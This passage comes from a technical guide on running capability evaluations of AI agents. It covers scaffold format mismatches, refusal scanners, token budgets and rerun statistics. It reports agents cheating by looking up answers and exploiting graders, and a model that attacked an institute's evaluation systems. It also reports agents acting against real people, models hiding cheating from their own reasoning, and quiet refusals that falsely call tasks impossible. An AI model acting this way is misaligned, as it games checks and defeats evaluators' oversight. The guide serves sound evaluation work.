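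If nearly every tool call fails to parse at the start of RL, the reward curve will stay flat. RL can also damage a model's tool-call format, as it did in Hao and colleagues' experiment. A common compromise is a short SFT stage on transcripts recorded in the test scaffold, followed by RL in that scaffold. OpenAI reworded another model's transcripts in gpt-oss's own style, but this wouldn't have been a substitute for recording them in the test scaffold, because rewording doesn't change which tools the transcripts use.

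### Checking for a mismatch

The easiest check is to replay a training example. The evaluator takes one transcript from the training data and feeds it through the test harness, using the recorded replies and tool outputs instead of live ones. At every turn, they save the token IDs that reach the model and compare them with the IDs used in training. They can ignore harmless differences, such as a changed date. The first unexpected difference, such as a missing marker at the start of the agent's turn, usually shows where the fault is.

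The replay should cover at least three turns, because dropped reasoning and altered tool calls appear only once there is a history. It should also use the software that will run the real test. According to Microsoft's documentation for its Agent-lightning training tool, identical requests can reach the model as substantially different tokens in different serving programs. The evaluator should compare the exact token IDs, which vLLM can return, because different token sequences can produce the same text. They can also print the tokens in the training example that count towards the loss and confirm that these stop where the agent's writing stops.

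This check finds accidental differences. If the transcripts came from an entirely different scaffold, the sequences will differ almost everywhere, and the evaluator needs to measure how much the mismatch hurts the model's performance instead.

The evaluator can measure the rate of malformed calls in the test scaffold before and after fine-tuning. A rise suggests that training taught the wrong format. But the rate can mislead if the evaluator doesn't also count the calls that the model should have made and didn't. In the Kimi K2 case, the share of invalid calls on vLLM rose from 12% before the fixes to 24% afterwards, but the number of valid calls more than quadrupled, because the model had hardly been calling tools before.

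The sample also has to be large. If 200 calls in a row parse correctly, the true error rate could still be as high as 1.5% at 95% confidence, and at that rate fewer than half of 50-call runs would have no bad calls. It takes about 3,000 clean calls, or 60 full runs, to show that at least 95% of runs would have none.

The most informative test is to run the trained model in its training format, on the same tasks. The evaluator should test the original model in both formats as well:

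| Trained model in the training format | Trained model in the test format | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Improved | Improved | Training transferred |
| Improved | No better, or worse | A format mismatch |
| No better | No better | Training failed, or the model can't do the task |

A scaffold with better tools could also produce the result in the middle row. If the original model does equally well in both scaffolds, better tools are an unlikely explanation.

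Finally, the evaluator can add a few hundred training examples in the test format and see whether the score recovers. These examples should come from easy tasks, because with hard ones a higher score could mean the model learned more about the subject. Thangarajah and colleagues' results suggest that a small set can be enough. Training on 576 solved tasks recorded in Claude Code raised another Qwen model from 42.8% to 52.8% in that scaffold. In the OpenCode scaffold, the gain was 1.6 points, which could easily be chance on a test of 500 tasks.

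For a model that the evaluator hosts but hasn't yet fine-tuned, the natural comparison is the developer's own service. This is in line with the International Network's advice to check a self-hosted model against published scores. Moonshot AI now publishes six checks for this purpose. The company says in *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* that it traced many reports of poor scores to wrong sampling settings, and then found widespread differences between hosting companies. The checks include whether the software passes earlier reasoning back to the model. The full set takes about 15 hours on two eight-GPU servers.

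A developer's service may include safeguards that don't come with the model's weights. Moonshot's service renames old tool-call identifiers and restricts the model to the tools listed in the request, which partly explains its perfect record. An evaluator should add the same safeguards before blaming the model for faulty calls that the official service would have prevented.

### Shouldn't a capable agent adapt?

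A sceptic could say that this is too generous. The prompt usually explains the format, and a person with the skill to break into a network could learn the format from that explanation. If a model can't follow written instructions for calling a tool, perhaps it isn't a capable agent.

Some strong models adapt well to different scaffolds. In the Qwen3-Coder-Next report, Claude Opus 4.5 scored between 77.8% and 79.0% on SWE-bench Verified in three different scaffolds, and DeepSeek-V3.2 scored between 67.2% and 72.6%. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) also reports stable results for a newer model when only the scaffold changed.

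But that stability seems to come largely from training on many formats. DeepSeek credits the variety of tools and layouts in its training data. Qwen's developers found that, with the amount of data held fixed, performance on SWE-bench Verified rose as they used more tool-call templates. MiniMax's *Aligning to What?* (2025) reports that an early version of M2, trained with many tools, did well on benchmarks but its performance dropped sharply when the scaffold changed. It became more robust after MiniMax also varied the prompts, environments and tool responses during training.

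A model can also be good at solving coding tasks and still fail to follow some tool-call formats. GLM-4.7 solved 70% to 74% of SWE-bench Verified in the same three scaffolds, but on Qwen's test of whether models follow the tool-call formats of five coding tools, it scored 100% on one format and 0% on another. GPT-5.2's scores ranged from 14% to 84%. Qwen designed the test around a skill it had trained its own model to have, so the ranking may favor its model, but that doesn't explain why another company's model scored so differently across formats.

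The evaluator's fine-tuning may itself have caused the model's rigidity. Qwen3-32B could use OpenCode's tools to some extent before it was trained on OpenHands transcripts. Counting its later failures with those tools against the model would treat a side effect of the training as a limit of the model.

The objection is stronger when the question is how a model will behave in one particular product, because users have to use that product's format. But an attacker can choose the scaffold or write a short program that translates one format into the other. A claim that the model cannot do something should therefore be based on its score in its best format. A failure is much harder to explain away when the test used the training format, the model's calls parsed, and its earlier reasoning was left intact.

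## Did the scaffold, the limits or a refusal cause the remaining failures?

Once an evaluator has ruled out broken tasks and format mismatches, some failed attempts will usually remain. The model may lack the ability, or the agent may have lacked a tool, run out of time or tokens, or refused to do the work. Transcripts contain signs of these problems, but a problem found in a failed attempt didn't necessarily cause the failure.

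### How to search the transcripts

*Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure for finding such problems. The evaluator states a question, collects the transcripts in a searchable database, reads some of them, and narrows the question to something observable. The evaluator then builds a scanner, which is an automated search for a pattern, done either by text search or by a language model following written instructions. Finally, the evaluator checks the scanner against human labels and analyses the results statistically.

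The first transcripts to read should include both successes and failures. Attempts that hit an error or came close to a limit are also worth reading, as are tasks with mixed results and cases where the agent solved a hard task but failed an easier one.

Their example began with unexpectedly low scores on Cybench, where agents made ten attempts at each of the 40 challenges, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. In the low-scoring attempts, the team found agents that called key steps "too dangerous" or stopped halfway. A text search for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry" found only a few cases, because the models refused in many different ways.

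The team then had a language model read each whole transcript and choose one of four labels:

- No refusal: the agent earnestly tries to solve the task.
- Partial refusal: it objects but still makes meaningful progress.
- Indirect refusal: it avoids the task without openly refusing.
- Critical refusal: it keeps refusing and never tries.

On 400 transcripts labelled by a researcher, the scanner chose the right label 99.0% of the time. On the simpler question of whether the agent refused at all, it had an F1 score of 0.998, where

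F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Precision is the share of flagged transcripts that really contain a refusal, and recall is the share of refusals that the scanner flags.

Even with that score, the definitions needed work. While reviewing the results, the team noticed that some models abandoned a challenge by claiming that it was unsolvable or that the sandbox was faulty. The team counted this as "indirect refusal", which is debatable because an agent that has run out of ideas may also call a challenge unsolvable, and sometimes the sandbox really is faulty. Dubois and colleagues suggest rerunning the attempts that contained refusals but don't report doing this, so their example doesn't show how much the refusals lowered the score.

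### Missing tools and weak scaffolds

Tool faults are the easiest to find, because they leave error messages such as "command not found", "module not found" or "permission denied". Installing the missing software or correcting the permissions fixes them. Kirgis and colleagues describe a hacking evaluation in which researchers at Transluce, which makes software for analysing transcripts, raised performance by 10% just by installing missing Python packages.

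Kirgis and colleagues also report that tool errors account for more than half of failed tasks in many agent evaluations. This is hard to interpret without knowing how often successful attempts also contain tool errors. Failed attempts are often longer, because the agent keeps trying until it reaches a limit, so they have more chances to include a harmless error. If 2% of an agent's commands return such an error, a success that took 30 commands has a 45% chance of containing at least one, while a failure that took 200 has a 98% chance.

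Kirgis and colleagues therefore recommend counting how often a fault occurs in successes and in failures, then calculating

risk ratio = success rate with the fault / success rate without it.

If 12 of 60 attempts with a tool error succeed, and 16 of 40 without one do, the ratio of success rates is 20% / 40% = 0.5. Tool errors are then a plausible cause of failure, but harder tasks may produce both more errors and more failures. Statistical controls can reduce this problem, though Kirgis and colleagues still advise against causal claims without an experiment.

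A scaffold can also lower an agent's score without producing an error message. On the Terminal-Bench 2.1 leaderboard, GPT-5.5 scores 83.4% in OpenAI's Codex and 78.2% in the benchmark's own scaffold. To check for broken scaffolds, METR's *Measuring Time Horizon Using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) looked for tasks where Claude Code and Codex did worse than METR's default scaffolds. Transluce's *Analysis Plans* suggests comparing a successful and a failed attempt at the same task. If the successful attempt used a feature that the failed attempt's scaffold lacks, the evaluator can add it and rerun the task.

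### Incomplete instructions and timeouts

The benchmark, the scaffold and the company hosting the model may each add instructions, so the evaluator should print everything the model received and compare it with the original task. An agent that asks for information the task already supplies, or always ignores the last requirement, may have received a truncated prompt. If text is missing, the evaluator should restore it.

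A benchmark's instructions can also conflict with the scaffold's. Kirgis and colleagues mention a benchmark where agents were instructed to abstain in some cases, while the scaffold's instructions encouraged them to return as much context as possible. Removing one of the conflicting instructions and rerunning the tasks would show how much the conflict mattered.

A timeout may appear as an error message, or the transcript may stop mid-action. The evaluator needs to know which limit the agent hit, because a command, a call to the model and the whole attempt can each have a separate limit. If a password search takes 20 minutes and the scaffold stops every command after ten minutes, a larger token budget won't help.

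The fix is to raise that limit, or to retry the call if the model's server was slow. METR added retries to Codex and Claude Code for requests that timed out. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) allowed 90 minutes for each call to the model and reran every attempt that reached this limit. Such reruns are easy to justify because a slow server has nothing to do with the model's ability.

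### Open refusals and quiet ones

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) studied 6,390 transcripts from nine anonymised models, which each made ten attempts at each of 71 hacking challenges. It found the worst problem by looking at transcript length. About 30% of the transcripts from one model, B4, were around 800 messages long, and 95% of B4's messages in them were variants of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that".

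B4 usually entered these refusals through the tool for submitting answers, which it called 60,000 times in 710 attempts, so a count of tool calls alone would have made it look very active. For another model, B5, 31% of transcripts contained a usage-policy warning.

Other models refused less openly. They made an attempt, then said the task was impossible, asked for help or gave the user instructions. On ten challenges that no model solved, 20–60% of the messages from three of the models contained statements like these. The same three models called a tool in fewer than 75% of their messages, although the scaffold told them to continue whenever they didn't call one.

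Suppose a model solves 20% of its attempts and refuses another 30%. Its success rate on the attempts it didn't refuse is 20 out of 70, or 29%. If it had never refused, its overall score could have been anywhere from 20% to 50%, and it may have refused harder tasks more often. AISI says B4 might have achieved a much higher pass rate, but that its data don't show whether fixing the refusals would have helped.

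To test whether refusals caused the failures, the evaluator can change the prompt or fine-tune the model to comply, then rerun the tasks. If the refusals come from a separate filter, the evaluator needs the developer to switch it off, as AISI arranges for some of its tests. Good containment is more important when the filter is off. In July 2026, agents in an AISI test with the filters off and internet access on took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations.

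Refusals can also spoil the training, because a model that refuses in every rollout produces the same flat reward curve as one that can't do the task.

### Token budgets

AISI's transcript study and the Cybench example both stopped attempts at 2.5 million tokens. More recent results suggest that this limit is too low for hard hacking tasks. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, about 8% of the institute's tasks were solved only after it raised the budget from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

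Each doubling of the token budget added roughly the same number of points. AISI warns that a model scoring 5% at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million, a gain of about 5.4 points per doubling. Attempts with the larger budget cost only about $10 on average, and none cost as much as $60.

A low token limit hurts performance most on long tasks. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that an agent uses millions of tokens on work that takes a skilled human an hour, and billions on work that takes a week. One of its cyber ranges would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased one model's time horizon at 80% success from about 40 minutes to about four hours.

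More tokens don't help everywhere. McFadyen and colleagues tested six models on five benchmarks outside cybersecurity, and compared each benchmark's usual budget with a larger one:

| Benchmark | Usual budget, in tokens | Larger budget | Average gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced maths) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
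| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

Scores on the two coding benchmarks rose little, partly because their usual budgets were already large. The FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems and varied widely between models.

An attempt that reached the limit while the agent was still making progress suggests that the budget was too small. If the agent was repeating the same failed command, more tokens are less likely to help. To measure whether the score was still rising, McFadyen and colleagues calculate

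g = [y(cap) − y(cap/2)] / log₁₀ 2,

where y is the score at a given budget and cap is the largest budget tested. A score of 38% at 25 million tokens and 41% at 50 million gives g ≈ 10 points per tenfold increase. They treat anything below 1 point as weak growth. All ten models they examined on AISI's hacking challenges were above that level at 50 million tokens, so even this budget didn't reveal their limits.

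The scaffold also has to let the agent use the extra tokens. When an attempt's running text passed 130,000 tokens, McFadyen and colleagues replaced the earlier messages with a summary so that the agent could continue. A fine-tuned model that has never seen such summaries may handle them badly, so the evaluator should include some in the training data. The summary also needs to preserve the task's instructions.

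The number of answers an agent may submit is another limit. Allowing repeated submissions raised the average score by 6 to 17 points, depending on the benchmark. Some of this gain may come from guessing, since the agent needed only one correct answer to succeed. For hacking tasks, the extra submissions are often realistic, because an attacker can usually tell whether a break-in worked.

### Repairing the cause and rerunning the tasks

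The best way to test a diagnosis is to repair the suspected fault, keep everything else the same, and run the same tasks again. The evaluator should also rerun them without the repair, because some failed attempts will succeed by luck. In the earlier example of METR's method, three of nine rerun attempts succeeded after repairs. An agent with a 20% success rate would have succeeded in about two of the nine without the repairs.

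Small reruns rarely establish what caused the failures. Suppose the score rises from 20% to 30%. With 40 attempts in each version, the 95% confidence interval for the change runs from a loss of about 9 percentage points to a gain of 29. With 200 attempts each, it runs from a gain of about 2 points to one of 18. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real gain of this size, the evaluator needs about 290 attempts in each version, or roughly seven per task for 40 tasks. These figures treat the attempts as independent. AISI has released a tool called optstop that reduces the number of attempts needed by continuing to run tests where the results are uncertain and stopping where they are already precise.

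The evaluator should check whether the fault disappeared as well as whether the score moved:

| After the repair, the fault is | The score | What this suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Gone | Higher | The fault caused at least some of the failures |
| Gone | Unchanged | Something else still stops the agent |
| Still there | Unchanged | The repair didn't work, so the diagnosis is untested |
| Still there | Higher | The change helped in some other way |

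It is best to test one repair at a time, then all the successful ones together. An agent that lacks a necessary tool and also runs out of tokens may need both repairs to succeed, in which case neither alone would raise the score.

Repairing the test may not be enough if the training had the same fault. Suppose a network scanner was missing from the sandbox during RL. The model may have learned never to call it, and installing it for the final test would then change nothing. The evaluator would have to repair the training sandbox and train again from a checkpoint saved before the model learned to avoid the tool.

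### Did the repaired agent cheat?

A repair can also raise the score by making cheating easier. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) searched its old transcripts and found agents that had passed by looking up answers. On Cybench, GPT-5 had done this three times and o3 once. On SWE-bench Verified, o3 had twice found a newer version of the code that contained the fix.

Other agents exploited the grader. In one task, GPT-4o was supposed to use a specific weakness to make a server stop responding. It flooded the server with random data instead, and the grader accepted this.

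Agents in these tests most often used the internet to install software, so giving them access can fix a missing tool, but it can also expose the answers. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* now calls for running coding tests offline, while cyber tests allow software installation and access to a list of approved websites. An evaluator who takes a coding test offline should install the necessary packages beforehand, or the tool errors will return.

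Successful cheating was rare on most of CAISI's benchmarks, but attempts were much more common. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that the share of runs with an attempt ranged from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* says these figures are lower bounds because its monitor may miss some cases.

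Asking the agent isn't a reliable check. When AISI asked, models described their attempted cheating as wrong less than half the time, and they often hadn't mentioned it in their reasoning.

Even a few false successes can change the result of a repair test. Suppose the repair raises the score from 40 successes in 200 attempts to 60 in 200, but the agent looked up the answers in eight of the new successes. Without those eight, the score is 26%, and the interval for the change runs from a loss of about 2 points to a gain of about 14. The evaluator should block the source of the answers and rerun those eight attempts, because the agent might have succeeded without looking up the answers.

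Cheating can also be a sign of a faulty task. In one AISI test, a configuration error had made a task impossible, and the model tried so persistently to get around it that it attacked the institute's evaluation systems. If agents keep trying to cheat on one task, the evaluator should check that the task has a legitimate solution.

### How reliable are the reviewers?

Human and AI reviewers often disagree about why an agent failed. In Kirgis and colleagues' comparison of reviewers on τ-Bench's airline tasks, some agreement would have occurred by chance, which Cohen's kappa corrects for:

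κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance would produce. Their published counts give these values:

| Reviewers | Agreement | κ |
|---|---|---|
| Kirgis and colleagues, and the Amazon team | 82% | 0.64 |
| Kirgis and colleagues, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80% | 0.60 |
| GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80% | 0.54 |
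| Kirgis and colleagues, and GPT-5 | 72% | 0.44 |

Claude agreed with the researchers almost as well as the second human team did. But the AI models' false alarms would make an agent look more capable than it is.

Using several AI reviewers helps only if they make different mistakes. In *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025), CAISI had three models rate, from 1 to 10, their confidence that an agent had cheated, and reported cases with an average rating of at least 5. In Kirgis and colleagues' comparison, Claude repeated at least six of GPT-5's 12 false alarms, so requiring both models to agree would have removed at most half of them.

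CAISI found that its reviewers became more reliable when they could see the task's intended solution and whether the agent had passed. It also gave them examples of what to flag and what to ignore. To diagnose failures, Dubois and colleagues suggest asking a model to find where the agent first departed from the intended solution, which may be long before the error message that ended the attempt.

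The biggest risk is that reviewers will find an excuse for every failure. Long transcripts nearly always contain an error, a slow command or an unclear instruction, and a reviewer looking for a fixable cause can blame any of them. To prevent this, the evaluator can ask reviewers to predict, before any rerun, which failures a repair will fix. If they blame refusals for 30 failures and removing the refusals fixes only three, their explanations for the other failures also deserve less trust.
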